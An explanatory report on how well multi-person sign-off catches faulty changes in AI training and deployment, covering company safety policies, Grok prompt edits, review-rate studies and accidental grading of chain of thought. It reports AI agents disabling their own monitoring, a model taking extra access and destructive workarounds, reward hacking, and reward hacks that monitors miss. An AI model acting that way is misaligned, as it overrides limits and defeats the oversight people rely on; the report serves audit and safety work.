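# How much multi-person sign-off catches in AI training and deployment decisions

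## What multi-person sign-off is and where AI companies use it

Multi-person sign-off is a rule that a change cannot go ahead until someone other than its author has recorded an approval. Banks use it for payments, so the employee who enters a large transfer cannot also release it. Bankers call this maker-checker control or the four-eyes principle. Software companies use it for code, and AI companies use it both for code and for decisions with no close counterpart in ordinary software, such as whether to start training a model, let staff work with it or release it to the public.

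All of these are model changes, which here means any change to code, data, settings or release status that can affect how a model behaves. Even editing one sentence of a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a deployed model before each conversation, counts. A change's chain of approvals is the sequence of sign-offs and automatic checks it must pass. The chain's catch rate is the share of faulty changes it stops before they take effect. This rate is hard to estimate, partly because AI companies publish a fair amount about who signs but almost nothing about what the signers find.

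### One change on its way to the public

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants a model to write better software. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a reward function (code or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The engineer writes a new reward function that awards a point when no test of the finished program has failed. But a test that never ran has not failed either, so a model can earn the point by switching the tests off, and over thousands of attempts it may well learn to do that.

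The engineer submits the new function as a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. A colleague, often from the same team, reads the changed lines and approves them. Automatic tests also check that the function works and returns a score in the right format, but nobody signs off on them. They will pass this function unless somebody anticipated the case where the test never ran.

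Next, a more senior person or group approves the training run, based on a plan, a budget and perhaps a written argument that the run is safe. They rarely read the altered lines. After training, another approval opens the model to the company's own staff, and a final one opens it to the public. For both, the signers look mainly at test scores and reports on the model's behaviour. Only the colleague who signed first has read the reward function itself, so later signers can catch the fault only through its effects, for instance if an evaluation happens to show the model disabling tests.

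This sequence is typical, not universal. Some changes skip steps, and a small one can slip into a run that somebody approved weeks earlier.

### Keeping people from acting alone, and finding mistakes

Companies use multi-person sign-off to keep any single person from acting alone, whether a thief, an angry employee or someone in a hurry. They also use it to find honest mistakes.

A control can be good at keeping people from acting alone and still be poor at finding mistakes. Suppose an approver checks only that a request comes from a real colleague with a plausible reason. An intruder with one stolen password must still put a request in front of a second person, who may ask questions, and the request leaves a name and a time on record. But the approver will let the engineer's faulty reward function through every time, because the engineer is a real colleague with a good reason. Auditors call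 approval without examination rubber-stamping, and it weakens a control's ability to find mistakes much more than its ability to keep people from acting alone. An adviser with no power to block anything, on the other hand, may read closely and find many mistakes.

The distinction matters for reading the companies' documents, because AI companies first wrote about sign-off as a security measure. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a set of recommendations from 2023, called for "two-party control" over every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their time. Nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic called this design multi-party authorization, a term that fits any technical lock that blocks an action until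 a second person approves it. As precedents, it cited vaults that open only with two people's keys, which exist to stop theft, and quality rules for manufacturing, food and medical devices, which exist largely to catch errors. However, the dangers it named were advanced attackers and insiders.

Later plans kept that emphasis. In October 2024, on the page where it logs changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) listed plans for multi-party authorization and mandatory review of production code. It said the aim was to end lasting, high-level access to model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The company also planned to have its security team review changes to infrastructure. Anthropic called these plans non-binding and did not specify whether a researcher's reward function counts as production code. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from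 the attackers that its security standard had to withstand. This exception is notable because the main argument for multi-party authorization was that it reduces insider risk.

The other two companies describe similar controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists multi-party approval among the access controls on unreleased weights. For models that have substantially sped up AI development, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level that may include measures against "unilateral access".

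None of this protects against the faulty reward function. The fault can get in without anyone stealing or tampering with the weights, because training is authorized to change them and does so in whatever direction the function rewards. Catching such a fault depends on the quality of the code review and of the approvals for training, internal use and release.

### Who approves training, internal use and release

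The companies set out those larger approvals in their frontier safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ a good deal in how precisely they name the signers.

Anthropic states most clearly who must sign off. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. Their decision covers the risk assessment and any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in governing the company, normally learn of the decision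 afterwards. They must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to dangers that other developers already create.

The signature therefore covers a periodic report, not each model or run. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions between reports, but Anthropic does not define which ones are relevant, and a new reward function would presumably not be among them. The company plans to rely on monitoring for changes of that size, by logging all critical development activity and having AI search the logs for, among other things, training processes or data that conflict with its constitution, the public document on how its models should behave. Monitoring may be a better way to find the fault than another signature, but no change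 has to wait for it.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from several departments recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model at the "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. OpenAI first placed a model at the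 Critical level in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

The newest rules on training come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

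Writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the journalist 卜 described OpenAI's sign-off procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). Once the safety case for a training run is ready, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run alone. OpenAI also has a plan to pause the affected runs if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice at the time.

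On paper, this is the strongest of the three companies' rules for training. Under the 2025 arrangement, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice that leadership may reject, whereas any one of the reviewing leaders can now stop a run. The dissent report also gives somebody the task of looking for mistakes. The guidelines cover the kind of fault in the example, too. 卜 reported that OpenAI wants AI agents to find and repair training tasks in which a model could score well by exploiting the scoring.

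The texts are vaguer about internal use and release. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may get approval for continued development and internal use, and OpenAI may deploy it. The company records why it considers the risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI names no individual signer there and refers readers to the older framework for detail. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It assigned sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to the first stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to the second, and protection against misuse to the third.

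Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model's risk is acceptable for both development and deployment if the model stays below every capability level Google tracks, such as the ability to give material help with a biological weapon. If the model reaches one of these levels, an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before external deployment. For the levels that concern AI research and misalignment, that function must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Further development does not require such a decision on deployment safeguards.

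Google does not say in the framework who sits on this governance function. The framework's section on governance structure is one short paragraph, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly calls thin. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names the body that approves model releases, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, but not its members.

The faulty reward function would easily pass through this system. After a round of post-training, the stage that usually includes reinforcement learning, Google checks whether the model has become materially more capable to decide whether it needs a full assessment. A model that had learned to switch off tests but was otherwise no more capable would not necessarily trigger one. This reflects the framework's scope more than a defect in it. Google wrote the framework for severe risks, and Anthropic likewise limits its policy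 to catastrophic ones. Most faulty changes pose neither kind of risk, so catching them depends on everyday code review, about which the companies publish very little.

The policies also leave out nearly everything an outsider would need to judge how well sign-off works. They give no figures for how many changes a reviewer handles in a day, how long a review takes, how often changes are rejected or vetoed, or how many approved changes later proved faulty. Anthropic has reported some procedural lapses, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late in 2024, but lateness is little evidence of how well anyone read them.

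### Four factors

Without such figures, the catch rate has to come from its parts. For one human approval there are four of them:

catch rate = coverage × visibility × noticing × acting

Coverage is the share of changes that reach a human approver, counted here only among faulty changes. Visibility is the chance that the fault shows in the material the approver gets. Noticing is the chance that the approver sees a visible fault, and acting is the chance that the approver then stops the change. Each share is measured only among the changes that remain from the step before, so multiplying them is exact even if the four are related.

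Take 100 faulty changes and some invented numbers. Suppose 90 of the changes reach an approver, and the fault shows in half of those, which makes 45. The approvers notice 60% of the faults that show, or 27, and stop the change nine times out of ten, which leaves about 24 catches:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24

If the company's approvers noticed every fault in front of them, the total caught would rise only to about 40, because 55 of the faults never reached an approver in visible form. The catch rate is the product of four factors, so it can't exceed the lowest of them. If visibility is 0.5, for example, the catch rate is at most 50%, even if the other three factors are perfect.

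The problem in the reward function can get past the reviewer at any of the four points. The engineer might have made the change in a settings file that nobody reviews. The pull request might show only that the function counts failures, while the code that decides how to record a skipped test sits in another file. The reviewer might have both files open and still not notice the problem. One example of a model at the middle tier of loss-of-control risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a model that can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. Finally, the reviewer might spot the problem, raise it, and accept a promise to fix it in the next run.

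In a real sign-off chain, automatic tests remove some faults first, and the formula applies to the faults that remain. Reviewers who have similar training and see the same material tend to miss the same faults, which is called dependence. Two independent reviewers who each notice 60% of visible faults would together notice 84%, but dependence usually makes the total lower.

The numbers also have to fit the type of fault in question, because reviewers may notice ordinary software bugs far more often than faults in reward functions. The most direct remedy is for the company to insert harmless errors on purpose, called seeded faults, and count how many the reviewers find.

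### Who needs an estimate

Several groups will soon have a use for such a figure. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), explains that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

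It is not yet clear how thorough these audits will be. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working within that limit can confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer signed the Risk Report. To judge what problems sign-off catches, an auditor would also need review logs, rejection counts and the results of any tests using deliberately planted faults.

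## Which changes reach an approver, and whether the control lasts

An auditor who does obtain the review logs can start with coverage. It is the easiest of the four factors to measure because it depends only on whether a change reached an approver, not on how carefully the approver read it. But a company can still get it badly wrong by counting only the changes that entered its review system.

### Counting what skipped review

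The count should start from what is running, which at an AI company includes the code on the training and serving machines, the settings of each training run, the current system prompt and the exact version of the model that users reach. The auditor lists every change to these over a period such as a month and looks for an approval to match each one. An approval matches only if someone other than the author gave it, before the change took effect, for the version that went live. The approved version can differ from the one that goes live. On the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, an author can add lines after a colleague has approved a change, unless the project has turned on a setting that cancels the old approval.

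Some of the unmatched changes will be emergency exceptions, since companies commonly let an engineer fix a broken service first and get approval afterwards. That is sensible, but an approval given after the change can't prevent it, so it doesn't count towards coverage. If exceptions keep becoming more common, the company may be having more emergencies, or staff may be using the exception to avoid waiting for approval.

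Shared credentials are harder to count. If three engineers use the same administrator account, the log can show different names for a change's author and approver even when one person did both. When an AI agent works under an employee's account, the log also doesn't separate the agent's actions from the employee's. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring".

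Some kinds of change have no rule requiring review. These might include a new mixture of training data or a different weight on one part of a reward function. An auditor who looks only for violations will miss unreviewed changes of these kinds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 changes took effect in a month. Of these, 700 were pull requests, and 680 of those had a proper approval. The other 300 had none: 200 were edits to settings that no rule covers, 60 were emergency fixes and 40 came from a shared account. Coverage is therefore 68%, although the company could truthfully report that it reviews 97% of pull requests.

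The catch-rate formula depends on the share of faulty changes that reach an approver, which may be even lower. If 2% of the approved changes are faulty and 4% of the others are, the approvers see only about 52% of the faulty changes. The others could have a higher fault rate because people made them in a hurry or didn't expect anyone to look.

### Two edits to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new line in its public system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). The company reversed the edit once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin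 said the system was "working as it should". Making the prompt public did allow users to catch the change, but the system failed as sign-off because the change went live without an approver.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but said that it "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. VentureBeat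 pointed out at the time that xAI had not explained how the change got past the existing process.

It is unclear from Babuschkin's account of the February edit whether any rule required a second person to approve the change. By May there was such a rule, but at least one person could still change the live prompt without following it. A technical lock that requires more than one person to approve a change is meant to close this gap. A much cheaper measure with the same aim is a program that compares the live prompt with the last approved text every few minutes and raises an alarm if they differ. Both the February and May edits would have set off the alarm, as long as the person making the edit couldn't also alter the approved copy.

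A promise of extra checks is not evidence of coverage either. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office about Grok's antisemitic answers, asked xAI in July which checks it had actually put in place since May.

Outsiders learned of both edits because the prompt was public in one case and the answers were bizarre in the other. An unapproved edit that made a chatbot slightly more flattering might have lasted for months, so the number of known incidents is weak evidence of how often changes skip review.

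### Review rates in open-source projects

AI companies don't publish their coverage, so the best available figures come from open-source projects, where pull request histories are public. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a human other than the author left a formal review within eight weeks.

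By this measure, review of ordinary pull requests has stayed close to 80% since early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI use was 71% in June 2026, although the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of pull requests. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but under 30% from February 2026 onwards and 19.8% in June. Bodkin and colleagues treat the accounts as automated, though they picked them by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the code.

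These accounts' share of merged pull requests also grew from 4.7% to 15.2%, which lowered total coverage even though the rate for everyone else barely changed. Based on the summed monthly counts for all groups, total coverage fell from about 77% in March 2024 to about 68% in June 2026. A company that reported only its rate for ordinary changes would miss this decline.

However, much of the drop among high-volume accounts seems to come from projects that entered the sample later. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, humans reviewed about 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. That rate is low, but it had varied between 29% and 53% since January, so it doesn't show a clear decline from one half.

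The amount reviewers wrote fell more sharply. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code were at 46% of the early 2024 level for ordinary pull requests and 36% for those with traces of AI use. Comments per ordinary pull request fell only by about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.1, because the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to about 600. The count per line is probably the better guide to missed faults, because more code usually contains more faults. But the line counts also include machine-generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have little reason to read.

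*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in 2,860 public projects that had pull requests from both people and coding agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones.

Whether this means better coverage depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues included the developer who had set the agent to work. Averaged over projects and over the whole period, that developer was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, and somebody else took part in 25%. For human-written ones, somebody other than the author took part in 48%. Agent-written changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones (about 65% against 48%) if the agent is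 considered the author and its operator an independent reviewer, but about half as much (25% against 48%) if the agent is considered a tool and its operator the author.

The second reading is the right one for multi-person sign-off. An operator who reads the agent's code may well find mistakes in it, but the operator also asked for the change and wants it merged, and nobody else has to agree to it.

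In a third sample, the share of pull requests with recorded human review depended heavily on whose account opened them. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined merged pull requests that people had opened with an AI agent's help. In 79.0% of them, nobody else had left a review or comment, compared with 19.8% of those written without AI. When the agent opened the pull request through its own bot account, fewer than 2% went without human attention. One reason may be that maintainers trust bots less. Another may be that a developer who checks a bot's pull request is recorded as a reviewer, while one who checks an agent's work before submitting it under their own name is not.

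The samples also differ in other ways. Bodkin and colleagues chose prominent AI developers and mostly pooled their pull requests, so the busiest projects dominate the results. Agarwal and colleagues chose projects that already used agents, and many of their averages weight all projects equally, whatever their size. Their data also begin when developers were new to agents and often merged the output unchecked, which left plenty of room for improvement. The typical project may well have become more careful while a few very busy accounts merge more and more unreviewed code.

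It is hard to say how much of this carries over to an AI company's private code, where the software may refuse to merge anything without an approval. The few public remarks from people at these companies are not reassuring. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only by exception. There is no number in either remark, and a person who barely looks at code may still be approving it.

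### When the approval covers the wrong part

A change can also reach an approver without the risky part getting any attention. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. These files are similar to the system prompt that xAI's employee edited. A careless line in one can affect everything the agent does afterwards, and no compiler or test will reject it.

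About 72% of these instruction changes received no substantive review. In a third of all cases, a person or an automated tool reviewed the pull request but commented only on other parts of it, and an ordinary coverage count would record those changes as reviewed. Reviewers probably commented elsewhere because 69% of the instruction changes came bundled with other files, usually code, which drew their attention.

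Yang and colleagues also counted reviews by AI. Only 595 of the changes, or 21%, had both a human reviewer and a substantive comment, and in some of those the comment came from the AI. Their sample also left out pull requests with no comment from anyone but the author, which suggests that the true rate of review is lower. But they called a review substantive only if it raised a concern, so a close human review that found nothing wrong would not count.

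### From examination to ritual

Every change can reach an approver without anyone examining it. In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a house, and the court relies on an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who has checked the loan records. After the housing crash, mortgage companies had employees sign these in bulk. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute, without verifying what he was swearing to. An auditor who only checked the files for signatures would have found nothing wrong. Lawyers for homeowners exposed the practice around 2010 by questioning the signers under oath. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to pay about $25 billion to settle claims over this and other abuses.

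The foreclosure cases show that people can sign off with little real checking, but not how this came about, since nobody had measured how carefully employees read affidavits before the crash. Hospitals offer better evidence because researchers have observed staff on the wards. Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow such rules, and cite adherence rates from about 50% to almost 100% of doses.

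Even a sign-off rate near 100% may not show that the second person checked independently. At an Australian children's hospital, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required an independent double-check. The nurses checked independently for 1.0% of the doses. For 92.5%, they did what researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse's answer or behaviour influences the second nurse. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. A code reviewer who reads the author's explanation before the code is primed in much the same way.

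Written records don't show this difference. One American rehabilitation unit raised its documented double-checks of insulin from 35% to 72% in about four weeks, partly by giving nurses stickers to sign. A Chinese hospital reported 100% compliance, based on inspections and nursing records. Both figures may be accurate, but neither measures how often the second nurse worked out the dose separately.

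In one study in the review, a check did nearly disappear. Researchers secretly observed nurses in a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns in February 2005, when a second nurse checked the dose calculation 79.3% of the time. A year later, that had fallen to 4.7%, even though the hospital had meanwhile given lectures, put up posters and introduced a written procedure to help nurses give drugs more safely. The researchers blamed the decline mainly on a shortage of second nurses and on reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues.

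By contrast, two-person checks of infusion pumps at an American children's hospital rose from 0% to 90% and stayed there. Staff had built the check into the pause they already took before each procedure, so nobody had to look for a colleague. But the study ran for only about six months, which is a short time to test whether a habit lasts.

In software, researchers usually look for rubber-stamping in approvals with no comment or only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the comment-free rate at 64.7% of pull requests and the LGTM rate at 18%. They themselves classed 18.9% of human comments on instruction files as rubber stamps. But a missing comment is weak evidence of a careless review. A reviewer can read a three-line fix carefully and have nothing to add, or correct the spelling in a change they don't understand.

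Nobody has measured well whether approvers catch fewer faults over time. That would require repeatedly testing the same approvers with the same kinds of fault over months or years. The Malaysian study comes closest to measuring the check itself, but it covers one ward at two points. The figures from Bodkin and colleagues cover more than two years, but they track comments, which could fall because the code got better or because discussion moved elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues mention a study by Yu and others that followed individual reviewers of agent-written code and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Those reviewers may have grown careless or learned that the agents were usually right.

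Approvers seem likely to examine changes less closely over time, but there is no good figure for how quickly this happens. Recent data from the approval chain in question is therefore a better basis for estimating its catch rate than an assumed yearly decline. Results from a control's first months will probably overstate how much it catches later.

### Signs in the log

A log of approvals can at least show where to look. These patterns suggest rubber-stamping, though each can have an innocent cause:

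- Approval times of seconds. Nobody reads 600 lines in 20 seconds. The reviewer may have gone through a draft with the author beforehand, though, so one fast approval means less than a steady run of them.
- No rejections. If a reviewer turned back even one change in a hundred, a run of 300 approvals without a rejection would happen only about 5% of the time. Requests for a fix should count as rejections here, since reviewers seldom refuse a change outright.
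- The same pair always approving each other. In a team of six that spread its requests evenly, each colleague would handle a fifth of an author's changes. If one colleague handles nearly all of them, and the favour goes both ways, they may have stopped checking. In one of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses said they were likelier to double-check when they had less confidence in a colleague. Sometimes, however, only two people understand that part of the code.

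Reviewers who know somebody is watching these numbers can easily improve them, for instance by leaving a file open for ten minutes before clicking "approve". They have a harder time faking an answer when an auditor picks a suspicious approval and asks them to explain what the change did.

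## Which faults an approver can see in a proposed change to a model

An approver can read a change closely, explain exactly what it did, and still miss a fault that was not in the material they reviewed. A fault may appear in one approver's material but not in another's, so visibility, the second factor in the catch rate, depends on the approver as much as on the fault.

| Where the fault shows | Example | Signer who could see it |
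|---|---|---|
| In the changed lines | A reward function that gives points for failed tests instead of passed ones | The code reviewer |
| Only in combination with code elsewhere | A reward function that receives the model's written reasoning through a helper function in another file | A code reviewer who opens the other file |
| Only in the data | Too many examples of refusing and too few of helping | Whoever approves the training run, if the plan describes the data as a whole |
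| Only after training | A model that gets around access restrictions when they block its task | Whoever approves internal use or release, if the behaviour has already come up in a test or in use |
| Nowhere, because something is missing | No training tasks that penalise getting around restrictions | Only a signer with a separate list of what should be there |

### From the changed lines to the finished model

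Code review is well suited to finding faults in the changed lines themselves. The sentence in Grok's system prompt about ignoring certain sources was such a fault, because a reviewer could see what was wrong with it without reading another file. Reviewers may still miss faults of this kind.

Faults in data are harder to see because each example can be fine on its own. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach AI agents to act safely, which made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. An approver who read a hundred of those examples might well have found them all reasonable. A table of refusals by writing style would have shown the fault, but nobody is likely to ask for one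 before the model starts refusing.

Other faults appear only once the model exists. When Anthropic's staff began using early versions of Mythos Preview, the model sometimes gave itself extra access or used destructive workarounds to finish a task. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour during training but could not tell how it would carry over to real work, and admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally. The most worrying behaviour appeared in complex internal use, not in the evaluations, so whoever approved that use could hardly have seen the problem in the test results. Those who approved the later release to selected customers could draw on experience from internal use, which is a good argument for releasing models in stages.

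Some evidence also appears during training, in the transcripts of the model's attempts. There are too many for people to read, so Anthropic has AI monitor them. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on known reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It did not reliably flag two kinds of hack that can look a lot like ordinary work. In one, the model did only the part of a task that would be graded. In the other, it gave a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it.

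A company can estimate how often its signers could have seen a fault by checking, for each past fault, whether the material each signer had would have shown it. People who already know about the fault will say yes too often. It is safer to have them point to the exact line, number or example that revealed the fault, and to count the fault as hidden from that signer if they can't.

### How a reward comes to depend on the chain of thought

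The best-documented fault that is visible only when several files are read together involves the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to fake a test result. If the reward function also evaluates the text and penalizes any such plan it detects, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer faking results or by no longer mentioning the plan. Training will reinforce whichever works.

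Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all meant to keep rewards from depending on the chain of thought. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the model's reasoning (Anthropic, 2025). All three companies nevertheless trained on the chain of thought by accident.

The following sequence is invented, but it shows how easily this can happen:

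1. An engineer writes a helper function that turns the record of an episode, meaning one attempt at a task, into plain text. The text contains the task, the model's actions and its answer.
2. Another team builds a training environment, which is a set of tasks with its own tools and reward function, for office work such as editing spreadsheets. The reward function sends the helper's text to a grader, a language model that scores the work. A reviewer reads the grader's instructions, finds them sensible and approves.
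3. Months later, somebody adds the chain of thought to the helper's text, because the people who monitor training for misbehaviour need to read it. A reviewer who knows about the monitoring approves this too.
4. The office-work grader now receives the chain of thought. Nobody has edited that environment since its approval, so no pull request brings it back to a reviewer.

Each edit is correct on its own, and both reviewers did what a reviewer normally does. The automatic tests still pass because the grader returns a score in the right format. The people who write the plan for the next training run may state in good faith that rewards do not depend on the chain of thought. After training, a model that has stopped writing about its cheating may look better behaved than its predecessor.

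Leaking the model's reasoning to the grader does not always affect the score. If the reward code only checks whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right number, the score will be the same whatever the model wrote beforehand. A language model that grades the whole attempt is more likely to mark down reasoning that admits to cheating.

### Anthropic's errors and Redwood's criticism

Anthropic reports that a technical error in Mythos Preview's training gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating software through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score answers by what people are likely to prefer, so it could have influenced the reward. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6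 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know how much this error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without giving itself away. When reasoning at length, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. But Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, so the rise may be unrelated to the error. Anthropic said that this and its other mistakes in developing the model, including some in monitoring and security, reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

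Opus 4.6 also had a separate error of the same kind, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic reported that error in the model's system card but did not notice the much more common one in the same model. This is to be expected when faults are in the connections between pieces of code, because a reviewer who checks the repair of one connection sees only that the repair works and learns nothing about the other connections.

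Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first error. It guessed that many groups had been building training environments in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the chain of thought, and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing this. Redwood called this guess wild speculation. The guess is consistent with the error staying within three areas, but so is a single faulty component that only those areas used.

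Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, for instance by inspecting a random sample of what the reward functions received. It estimates that building a process to catch most such environments before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are also guesses, made from outside and with hindsight. The estimate of a few hours seems reasonable for an error that affected several percent of episodes, but the smaller error would have been much harder to find by sampling.

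An approver would also need to know whether graders are allowed to see a model's reasoning. Redwood Research described an earlier case in which graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. An approver could have seen the chain of thought in the grader's input and had no reason to object.

Redwood did not consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its argument that the model was safe. Anthropic probably took more care over the parts of its plan that it considered more important.

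### OpenAI's scan of its past training

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its rewards away from the chain of thought, since OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake, which it found by running an automatic detector on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scan showed that graders had access to the chain of thought during part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. The models' frank reasoning was therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI had trained them, and a release approver who relied on it would have made the same error as Redwood.

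OpenAI then investigated whether the leak had made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. It compared graders that had access to the chain of thought with graders that did not, and found no measurable effect on the rewards. Its "monitorability" score, a measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, all but one with more affected samples than any released model had. The features of the reasoning that it examined did not change substantially.

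Redwood had seen a draft, and OpenAI had added information in response to Redwood's questions. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and concluded that the evidence removed 80% of the extra worry it would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

These tests could still miss small or rare effects. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders that did not see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If those two graders disagree 3% of the time, which Redwood finds plausible, the comparison could miss an effect on 1% of the scores.

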